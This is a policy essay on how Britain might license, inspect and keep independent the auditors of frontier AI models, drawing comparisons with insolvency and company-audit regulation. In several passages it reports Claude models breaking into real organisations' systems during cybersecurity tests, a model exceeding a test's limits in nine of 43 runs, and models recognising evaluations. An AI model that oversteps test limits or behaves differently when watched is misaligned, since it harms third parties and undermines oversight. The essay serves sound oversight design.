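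Auditors could choose whichever body was most lenient. RUSI sees this as a weakness of anti-money-laundering supervision, in which professional bodies supervise members who can leave if the supervisor gets tough. A body's incentive to be lenient would be far stronger in AI auditing. ICAEW would lose less than 1% of its licence holders if a firm with five insolvency practitioners left. If two bodies each licensed 25 AI auditors, either would lose a fifth of its fee income if a firm with five auditors left. Its disciplinary committee would know about that potential loss when deciding whether to discipline the firm's senior partner.

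Developers that wanted an easy audit could shop around too, by choosing auditors from the more lenient body, so even a conscientious auditor might lose work by staying with the stricter one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but these would not help if the bodies had different standards.

It is hard to prove that professional bodies compete by being lenient. The best recent figures come from company audit, where the four supervisory bodies check whether auditors have kept their training up to date. Their results for 2025 were very different:

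| Body | Training records checked | Judged inadequate or non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| ACCA | 243 | 117 (48%) |
| ICAEW | 150 | 29 (19%) |
| Chartered Accountants Ireland | 223 | 0 |
| ICAS | 118 | 0 |

Chance can't explain a gap between 48% and zero in samples of this size. ACCA's auditors may be worse at keeping records, or ACCA may be stricter. ICAEW also had new rules that some members may not have read. The grades for audit work show a different pattern. On a scale from A down to D, ICAS, which found no fault with anyone's training records, gave a C to 80% of the firms whose audits it inspected, while Chartered Accountants Ireland gave a C to 2%. The FRC advises caution in comparing the bodies, because they visit different firms every year and use different methods.

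If the FRC can't easily tell which of four long-established bodies is strictest, a new AI regulator would be unlikely to notice that one body had started to relax its standards. Beginning with one licensing body would be safer. If Parliament wanted more than one, it should require a common examination, as in insolvency, and a single grading method for inspections. It should also stop auditors from changing bodies during an investigation. The bodies could then compete on training, fees and service.

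Professional bodies can take a long time to agree on common rules. Company auditors need 36 months of supervised work experience, part of it in audit, and until recently each qualifying body required a slightly different amount of audit work. The bodies have now agreed on a minimum of 44 weeks for 2026.

### Whether a UK licence would count abroad

Most frontier developers are American companies, and even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, has an American owner. A British licence would matter little if it applied only to audits of developers based in Britain.

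Parliament could instead apply the audit duty to any company that offers a frontier model to British customers. Company audit provides a precedent, because a foreign company's access to the British market brings its auditor under British rules, wherever the auditor works. Foreign companies with shares or bonds on the London market usually have foreign auditors, and the FRC regulates many of these as "third country auditors". *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its oversight responsibilities during 2021/22* (2022) devotes a chapter to this task.

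A developer in San Francisco could respond to a British audit requirement by commissioning the audit, asking Britain to accept one it already has, or withdrawing the model from British users. Its choice would depend on the cost of the audit and the value of the British market. Britain would have little leverage if it demanded a separate audit by someone who had passed a British examination, particularly if the developer already paid for one in Illinois.

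A British licence could help auditors find work in some places, but they would sometimes still need local permission. A respected licence would be useful evidence of the "demonstrated competence" required in Illinois, and of meeting the similar test for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. It would also help show that auditors are adequately qualified evaluators under the EU's code of practice. But an organisation making the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would still need a licence from the US Under Secretary, and anyone selling covered audits in California would still have to register there from 2029.

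Mutual recognition would be the better long-term solution. Each country would accept the other's qualification, sometimes with an extra test on local law. An American auditor might have to learn British reporting rules but would not have to prove again that they could design a model evaluation. The consortium led by BCS is due to recommend how to make its skills framework and professional standards compatible with those used abroad, including in the EU and the US.

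Progress is likely to be slow. British audit qualifications are long established, yet the FRC and the Department for Business and Trade are still seeking recognition agreements for company auditors with the EU, India and South Africa. AI auditing has no agreed qualification to recognise, and the United States has no single authority for Britain to negotiate with as long as each state writes its own rules.

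In the meantime, Britain could recognise foreign auditors one at a time. The oversight regulator could give an experienced American assessor a temporary licence after reviewing a past audit and checking for conflicts of interest. The assessor would have to accept British inspection and keep working papers where inspectors could read them. Otherwise the regulator would struggle to tell whether it should withdraw the licence.

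## Whether inspectors could check an AI auditor's work

An inspector who opens the furniture maker's file can look for a valuation of the saws, the bids for them and the creditors' approval of the liquidator's fees. The *Statements of Insolvency Practice* set out what the liquidator should have done, which makes many failings easy to spot. Nobody has written equivalent rules for frontier AI audits, and much of the evidence never leaves the developer's computers. A review that METR published in October 2026 illustrates what an inspector could and couldn't check.

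### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models, published with some passages removed. In the section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, Anthropic builds its case from eight numbered claims. These include the claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that its description of the possible threats is good enough.

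Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions.

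The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The public could read their opinion that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but not the examples in the internal version that had persuaded them.

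### The records an auditor would have to keep

The file for this review would contain only the internal report, the drafts, Anthropic's comments and the reviewers' notes. For a review of an earlier Anthropic report in February 2026, METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). An auditor who tested a model would have far more records to keep.

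| Record | What an inspector could check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, with its safeguards, tools and instructions | Whether the auditor tested what the developer released |
| Every test script and transcript, including failed runs | Whether the auditor left out inconvenient results |
| How the auditor chose documents, transcripts and interviewees | Whether the developer steered the auditor towards its best work |
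| Dated copies of internal documents, and notes of interviews | Whether the evidence supports the report |
| All drafts, with the developer's comments | Whether the developer softened the findings |
| Disagreements within the audit team | Whether the report sounds more certain than the auditors were |
| Each auditor's financial and personal ties to the developer | Whether the auditor was independent |

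The first record has to be detailed, because a model's name is a poor guide to how it will behave. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk from a model by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool, without retraining the model. They call this "configuration drift". Even the developer can miss such changes. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. If an auditor had examined the model during those months, an inspector could check the file to see whether the auditor had asked for proof that the classifier was running.

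The record of how the auditor chose the evidence matters just as much. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. An auditor who randomly sampled the original 141,000 could not have found it, however large the sample. The file should therefore show who compiled the list of transcripts and how the auditor checked that it was complete.

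After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned corrections, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This practice could become a rule for licensed auditors, and an inspector could then compare the two versions in an afternoon.

### Whether an inspector could see material at the developer's premises

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its information similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This access should improve audits, but much of the evidence may stay on Anthropic's systems, which a professional body's inspector has no right to access. The FRONTIER Act could also limit the evidence available to inspectors, since it would let a developer restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking.

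For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used this deeper access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An inspector with only the published version would know roughly what was missing, but could not tell whether METR had interpreted it sensibly. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

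Inspectors can need access to private documents to check even simple arithmetic. Anthropic's public report said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An inspector with the private report could redo that calculation in minutes.

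Parliament could solve the access problem by giving inspectors the same right to see the evidence as the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to protect secrets during an audit, and these would also work for an inspection. The inspector could use a monitored company laptop, read documents on site, or work in a "clean room", a closed environment that companies use to examine each other's confidential data before a merger.

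The developer could also store the complete file while the auditor kept a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An inspector could then confirm three years later that the file was the original. The law would have to require the developer to preserve the file, because a duty on the auditor alone would not stop the developer from deleting it.

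Developers could reasonably object that every extra reader might leak their secrets, and that an inspector who visits several rivals will learn secrets from all of them. Brundage and colleagues mention the same worry about auditors with more than one client. But if there were only five audits a year, two or three inspectors could cover them all. Those inspectors could be security-cleared and banned from joining a developer for some years afterwards.

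### Whether a test could be repeated

To repeat a test exactly, an inspector would need the same model, safeguards, tools and instructions. A developer may replace a model within months, while an insolvency practitioner typically waits about four years for a visit. Developers would therefore have to keep a working copy of every audited model, even after withdrawing it from sale. The inspector would also need proof that the copy was genuine. For their second level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical "signatures" that show whether two models are the same. Inspectors could use these to check archived models.

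An exact copy can still give different results, because a model does not do the same thing every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. If that is the true rate, an inspector who repeated the test ten times would have about a one in ten chance of never seeing this behaviour. A different result is therefore poor evidence that the auditor made a mistake, unless the inspector has run the test many times.

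Some tests should not be repeated. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard. A safe version would be a different test, so the inspector would learn little about the original result if the model behaved well in it.

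Marking the old transcripts again would often be cheaper. A second assessor could read them without knowing the first one's verdict, even if the model no longer existed. RSM's team had colleagues recheck some of its debt cases, and a similar exercise would show whether AI auditors agree on, say, how much a model's answer would help an attacker. It would not show whether a cleverer test would have produced a more dangerous answer, so inspectors would sometimes have to write new tests for the archived model.

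Models also often recognise tests, which limits what anyone can conclude from a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### The standard an inspector would apply

In a compliance audit, the inspector can judge the auditor's work against the developer's own frontier AI framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 helps with management procedures. Neither specifies how much evidence an auditor needs before agreeing that the risk from misalignment is low.

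Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other experts could then judge the investigators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits this has limits. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code.

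This is a good argument against writing a detailed rulebook for adequacy assessments now, but a much weaker one against rules on how to run an audit. An auditor can record every test run and keep every draft whether or not scientists agree on how to measure misalignment.

For everything else, auditors could set their own standard before they start by writing a short plan that lists the claims they intend to test, the number of runs and the results that would count against the developer. The inspector would then compare the work with the plan. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires an IVO to submit its methods to get a licence. Auditors would still need to be able to depart from the plan, because the most important problem may turn up halfway through, but they would have to record why.

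METR has already bound itself to one rule that an inspector could enforce. It reserves the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, and its reports include a statement about this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. An inspector who could read the redacted passages could check whether that was true.

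### Checking the process and checking the conclusions

Insolvency inspectors mostly check process. They ask whether the liquidator got a valuation, and leave commercial decisions alone unless something looks badly wrong. For an AI audit, the process includes the auditor's independence, sampling and records.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An inspector could check that from financial declarations, but friendships are harder to check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges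 is a harsh critic of the whole arrangement, but the comparison is fair. An equally strict rule might exclude much of such a small field. Inspectors could at least insist that nobody with a close personal tie to a developer signs its audit.

The conclusions of an audit are harder to inspect. The table goes through the main statements in the October review.

| What METR's reviewers stated | Could a second reviewer check it? |
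|---|---|
| They used only Anthropic's internal report | Yes, from their files and emails |
| Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes | Yes, by comparing the drafts |
| Withheld examples make the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence does | Mostly, by reading both versions, though how much weaker is a matter of opinion |
| The risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Partly, by testing the models, but the step from test scores to risk takes judgement |
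| The report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment | Partly, by checking whether the reviewers dealt with all eight claims, but experts could disagree about the verdict |
| Their methods might have missed a higher risk | Hardly, without a better method to compare them with |

METR's earlier review, from May, contained both kinds of finding. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, which anyone with the responses could confirm. It also concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, even though Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. For that conclusion, METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any important field. A second reviewer could confirm that METR had this evidence and still think it deserved less weight.

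An inspector of AI audits should read some of the raw transcripts as well as the auditor's summary. Checking only the process would give clearer answers, but an auditor could keep immaculate records of a weak investigation. In RSM's study, an inspector who read only the paperwork would probably have missed much of the poor debt advice.

An inspector could check a conclusion fairly by giving the evidence to a second expert, who writes down an opinion before seeing the auditor's. If the two disagree, the inspector could ask both to explain, and discipline the auditor only if no competent person could have reached the auditor's view. Inspectors could also give auditors a fictional risk report with planted errors and count how many the auditors find. This would provide some evidence about the last row of the table, where the file is almost no help.

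METR was right to admit that its methods might miss something, but an auditor who attaches that warning to every finding can never be shown to be wrong. Inspectors should ask for reasons why the warning applies to the particular case, such as which test was missing and what result would have changed the auditor's mind.

### How much access each level of assurance needs

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each audit justifies. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

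| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch some safeguards off and read a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and gaps between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
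| 3: high | Years. The auditor gets full access to all models, can examine any decision and monitors the company continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

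They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become feasible by the middle of the year and the third possibly in early 2027, if investment began soon.

An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor could reproduce some of the developer's own tests and then confirm that the developer had followed its release procedure. The second conclusion is much more useful, but it still depends on the developer not actively deceiving the auditor.

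The October review involved less access than even the first level, because the reviewers read a report and did not test the models for the review. METR's new employee-like access is closer to the second level. The difference in access may affect the findings. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

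Inspectors would need more access for higher-level audits. For a first-level audit, the transcripts and an archived model might be enough. At the second level, the inspector would have to visit the developer to read the logs. A third-level audit never really finishes, so instead of waiting for a closed file, the inspector could join the auditors for a week, pick a recent decision to release a model and trace how they had examined it.

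In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, no oversight body sees unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself until the third level. A licensing law should introduce this oversight earlier. Auditors at the first level take most of what the developer tells them on trust, so checking whether they asked enough questions is particularly important.

### Who would complain about a poor audit

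If a liquidator sells an insolvent company's assets too cheaply, the creditors lose money and may complain. When an AI auditor is too lenient, the developer that hired the auditor has no reason to object, and the people at risk may never learn that an audit took place. The regulator would therefore need sources other than complaints to identify lenient audits.

Bad testing, unlike lenient conclusions, directly harms some people. All four incidents that Anthropic described took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic and the partner believed that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, which would have reason to complain if the partner held a licence.

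Incident reports could help inspectors identify lenient audits. Illinois and New York already make developers report certain incidents. After an incident, the oversight regulator could check whether the auditor had examined the part that failed during the most recent audit. Even a careful auditor can miss a rare fault, so the inspector would have to judge what a competent person with the same access would have noticed.

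The absence of incident reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious. Few regulators would have the resources to repeat that search, so they would depend on the developer to search thoroughly and report what it found.

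Changes in a developer's own ratings would be an easier warning sign to check. Between its two 2026 reports, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The models had improved in the meantime, which may justify the change. But when a developer corrects an old rating, as Anthropic did after it discovered the classifier gap, an inspector should ask why any auditor who accepted the original rating missed the mistake.

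Whistleblowers could tell inspectors about problems that don't appear in any document. A developer's safety engineer may know that the auditor never saw the worst test results, and a junior auditor may know that a senior colleague deleted an awkward paragraph. Both will probably have signed confidentiality agreements, so the law would have to let them speak to the professional body and the oversight regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing use or theft, but only at their fourth level.

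Auditors who complained about an audit would find it hard to stay anonymous. Only three people are named on METR's October review, so if one of them complained about it, the other two could easily guess who it was. Inspectors could avoid this by interviewing every member of the audit team in private after each audit, along with a few of the developer's staff. Nobody would then attract suspicion just by talking to an inspector.

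Outsiders who read audit reports closely are another source of complaints. Brinsa's article on the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates appeared five days after METR published its assessment, and it depended on what METR had been free to disclose. A complaints service for AI audits should accept complaints from such readers, even if they have lost nothing themselves. With perhaps five frontier audits a year, though, the regulator could inspect every one without waiting for a complaint.

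## Who holds the licence, who pays the auditor and who bears the loss

An inspector who finds a careless audit has to know whom to discipline. In insolvency, that is always a named person. If Ruth is the liquidator and a trainee at her firm sells the company's saws without a valuation, the recognised body asks Ruth to explain, and Ruth's licence is at risk. Anyone designing a licence for AI auditors would have to decide whether to copy this rule, who should choose the auditor, who should pay, and who should cover the damage when an audit misses something serious.

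### Whether to license the person or the firm

An auditor who holds a personal licence keeps her record when she changes jobs, whereas a firm with a bad record can close and reopen under a new name. She also has a strong reason to refuse when a colleague suggests a shortcut, because she can't blame the firm for it later.

Licensing individuals suits the small businesses with one or two practitioners that, according to the UK government in 2023, make up about 80% of the profession. It works much less well in the large firms that sell individual voluntary arrangements. If the owner of such a firm tells staff to sign up 500 debtors a week, a practitioner who objects may lose their job, and the owner can hire another. The recognised body can discipline each practitioner in turn, but it has little power over the owner, who holds no licence. One practitioner told the government that certain firms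 "can hide behind the licenses of the Insolvency Practitioners they employ".

The accountancy firm Grant Thornton described another gap. Practitioners in the same small firm may hold licences from different bodies, so when one of them gets into trouble, the others may not find out.

Nearly everyone who responded to the consultation wanted the government to regulate firms, and in 2023 it promised to do so. Under its plan, every firm offering insolvency services, except sole traders, would need authorisation. Each firm would have to appoint a "senior responsible person" with enough authority to change how the firm works. This person would not have to be an insolvency practitioner. Firms that could do the most damage would face extra requirements. ICAEW's Regulatory Board wanted to go further and make the firm the main target of regulation, as in company audit. The government replied that this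 would mean rewriting much of the Insolvency Act and the rules made under it.

The plan has made little visible progress. In December 2025, ICAEW's *The waiting game* reported that officials were still working on the proposals and had nothing definite to share with practitioners. In June 2026, IFF Research still listed the regulation of firms as a proposed reform. Until Parliament acts, the closest substitute is the IPA's scheme for volume providers, which the Insolvency Service says covers firms as well as individuals. But the scheme is not a statutory licence, so a firm does not need it in the way Ruth needs her licence.

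#### Who is responsible when a team audits a model

A team will usually carry out a frontier audit. Suppose a lead auditor works with a biologist, a security engineer and a statistician, and the biologist wrongly concludes that a model's advice would not help someone make a pathogen. The lead auditor signs the report but could not have checked the biology. Withdrawing the lead's licence for that mistake would be harsh and would discourage people from leading audits.

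The lead auditor should answer for what a leader can control, such as choosing a competent biologist, allowing enough time and making sure the report states what the team could not test. The biologist should sign and answer for the biology section. The firm should answer for the budget, the deadline and any pressure on the team to soften its findings.

The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisation, not the partner who signs its reports. Under the U.S. House bill, subcontractors must follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO that hires them. A British scheme could license the lead auditor and also register the firm.

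Registering firms as well as people would cost more, and the auditing organisations are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. In a firm of 20 people, the lead auditors may also run the firm, so separate rules for the firm would add little. They would matter more in a large accountancy firm whose partners sell many other services to the same developer. Registration could start with a few basic conditions, with stricter ones for firms that have other business with AI companies.

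An AI audit licence should also require a named deputy for every audit. This would adapt an IPA rule that requires insolvency practitioners who work alone to name someone to take over their cases if they die or become unable to work. A lead AI auditor is more likely to leave partway through an audit to take a job with a developer.

### How an insolvency practitioner gets the job and the fee

In a creditors' voluntary liquidation, the directors usually propose a liquidator, but the creditors can nominate someone else, and their choice normally prevails. In a compulsory liquidation, which a court orders, the Official Receiver takes charge first. The creditors can then choose a practitioner, or the case can go to one on a rota. The Insolvency Practitioners Association reports that this rota changed from local to regional in autumn 2025.

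The insolvency practitioner's fee comes out of the insolvent company's assets before ordinary creditors receive anything. It can be a percentage of the assets, an hourly charge, a fixed sum or a mixture. The creditors, or a committee of them, normally approve it. A practitioner who wants to charge by the hour must first give them an estimate, and needs further approval to exceed it.

Under the Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016, an unsecured creditor can ask the court to reduce an excessive fee. The applicant needs the support of creditors owed at least 10% of the debt, or the court's permission, and normally has eight weeks from receiving the practitioner's report to apply. The applicant pays the costs of the application unless the court orders otherwise.

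These rights are of little use to a small creditor. If the furniture maker owes £400,000, the timber supplier's £8,000 is 2% of the debt, so the supplier would need the support of creditors owed another £32,000 to challenge the liquidator's fee. If the court then cut the fee by £10,000, the supplier's share of the saving would be about £200, and few people would go to court for that. A large creditor, such as the tax authority or a bank, would save more and might go to court, and the threat of a challenge may keep the fee down.

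A frontier developer has far more control over its auditor than an insolvent company's directors have over its liquidator. The developer picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire it the next year. People whom a dangerous model could harm have no vote on the appointment and no right to challenge it.

### The objection to letting developers choose

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the related proposals behind the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and requires AI developers to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do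 and cannot update rules quickly enough. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their standards.

The essay's objection is that competition can also push verifiers to be lenient, because the customer is the company under examination. Suppose three organisations have licences. One insists on two months of tests for biological misuse, while the others accept three weeks. A developer in a hurry will prefer three weeks. The strictest organisation can lose business without anyone lying or taking a bribe, and its managers will notice why. The licence sets a minimum standard, but commercial pressure pulls all three down towards it.

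AI Frontiers compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage-backed securities could choose the agency that would rate those securities most favourably, so competing agencies were under pressure to give favourable ratings.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, concluded that credit ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It found that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the top-rated ones were safe enough, which is the kind of judgement an AI auditor has to make. Investors can also compare thousands of ratings with later defaults, whereas AI catastrophes should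 be so rare that a lenient auditor could keep a good reputation for years.

Assessors can come under pressure over access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may hesitate to publish something damaging if they could lose access to the next model as a result. METR's October review of Anthropic shows that assessors can be critical even when the developer has a right of veto. But METR has a reputation for independence to protect, and a new firm with one client and staff to pay might behave differently.

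### Ways to make the auditor more independent

#### Banning financial interests

The most common safeguard is to bar auditors from owning part of the developer they audit, as the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both do for compliance audits. This ban is easy to check, but it does not cover several other ties between auditor and developer.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has written its own conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. An auditor in that position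 could gain a great deal from a favourable report without owning any shares.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would deal with the conflict of interest that job offers create, but they would also shut out some of the few people who understand frontier models. A reasonable version would bar people from auditing a former employer for two years but let them audit its competitors, as long as they no longer held shares in the old company.

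#### Fixed fees and fixed terms

A rule against results-based pay prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that the contract is renewed. An auditor who charges a flat $500,000 a year stands to earn $2.5 million by keeping a client for five years.

The law could instead require the developer to appoint its auditor for a fixed term of, say, four years, and to get the regulator's consent before ending the contract early. The auditor could then write a harsh report in the first year without losing the work. Towards the end of the term, the auditor would again worry about reappointment, unless the law also required rotation.

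EU law requires some issuers to rotate their credit-rating agencies, and in some cases to get two ratings. Rotation removes an auditor's hope of reappointment and brings in another who may notice what the last one missed. But a new audit team needs months to learn how a developer works. With three audit firms and five developers, each firm would soon return to a former client, so it would still have a reason not to offend anyone. Requiring two audits at once would let outsiders compare them, but would need twice as many experts.

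#### Assignment by a public authority

The authority could choose the auditor itself, much as the Official Receiver's rota supplies a practitioner when creditors don't choose one. The best evidence for this is a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a sample of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

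The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much assignment would achieve alone. Checks were an important part of the design, and a measurement of chimney smoke is easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

The oversight regulator should pick each auditor at random from the firms qualified for that audit, and the developer should be able to object only over a conflict of interest or a security risk. A random draw from all firms would work badly in a field with so few, because the draw might send a security specialist to a developer whose main problem was biological risk. If an official matched them by hand instead, a minister who wanted to please a developer could arrange a lenient auditor.

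#### Pooled fees

Developers could pay into a fund that pays the auditors. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund that would choose and pay assessors, with contributions of 0.05% of AI capital spending. At that rate, a developer that spent $20 billion would contribute $10 million, enough for perhaps ten audits at the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. The amount would not depend on who carried out the audit or what they found.

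The weak point is control of the fund. If the developers' trade association ran it, an industry body would still control auditors' pay. Pooling the fees would not help much either if developers could still choose their auditors, because auditors would still want repeat business.

Brundage and colleagues consider several arrangements of this kind, including payments by businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They find little evidence about how well the alternatives work, and recommend more research instead of a particular model. The Gujarat results are a good reason to try assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees, perhaps starting with the compliance audit, since the regulator could check its findings more easily.

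### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers proposes another solution, which is to require AI developers by law to carry liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to find out how risky the developer is. It could hire an assessor, charge a careless developer more and refuse to cover a reckless one. A lenient assessor would cost the insurer money, and the insurer probably wouldn't hire it again.

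Having insurers pay for the assessment gives the payer a reason to want an accurate answer, which none of the other remedies does. Brundage and colleagues also think this option deserves particular attention.

Insurers care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and a new safeguard would reduce the damage from a possible accident from $20 billion to $2 billion. The insurer would pay $1 billion either way, so the safeguard is worth nothing to it. Compulsory insurance therefore gives the weakest incentives to limit the largest disasters, which are the main reason for auditing frontier AI. An insurer might also prefer to hire a cheap assessor and raise the premium to cover the uncertainty.

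Insurers would also need reliable audits before they could do much to discipline bad auditors. According to Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and independent verification would help a market for insuring that risk to develop.

An article from the Institute for Law and AI reported that some major insurers had started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while specialists and start-ups offered to fill the gap. Its author works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has an interest in the growth of this market. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes the exclusions and finds that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are.

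CSIS recommends licensing independent verification organisations and creating a national database of AI incidents. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that Act, reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a limit. A backstop would make insurance easier to find, but developers and insurers would have less reason to worry about losses that taxpayers would cover.

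Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making frontier developers share liability for each other's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety and to share its own safety research. The developers would also know more about the risks than any outside insurer. But there are only a few of them, so one disaster could exhaust the fund, and they might agree not to scrutinise one another closely.

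Investors could take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that each developer pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices. If developers chose and paid the organisation that produced the index, it would have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies.

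### What an insolvency practitioner's bonds and insurance cover

Insolvency practitioners have three kinds of financial cover, and most of it protects creditors from dishonesty. The Insolvency Service's *Dear Insolvency Practitioner Issue 166* (2024) explains that a bond has two parts, one for each case and one that applies generally.

| Cover | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific bond | Losses from the practitioner's fraud or dishonesty in one case | Based on the value of the assets in the case, with a minimum of £5,000 |
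| General bond | Losses from fraud or dishonesty that a case-specific bond does not cover | £750,000 |
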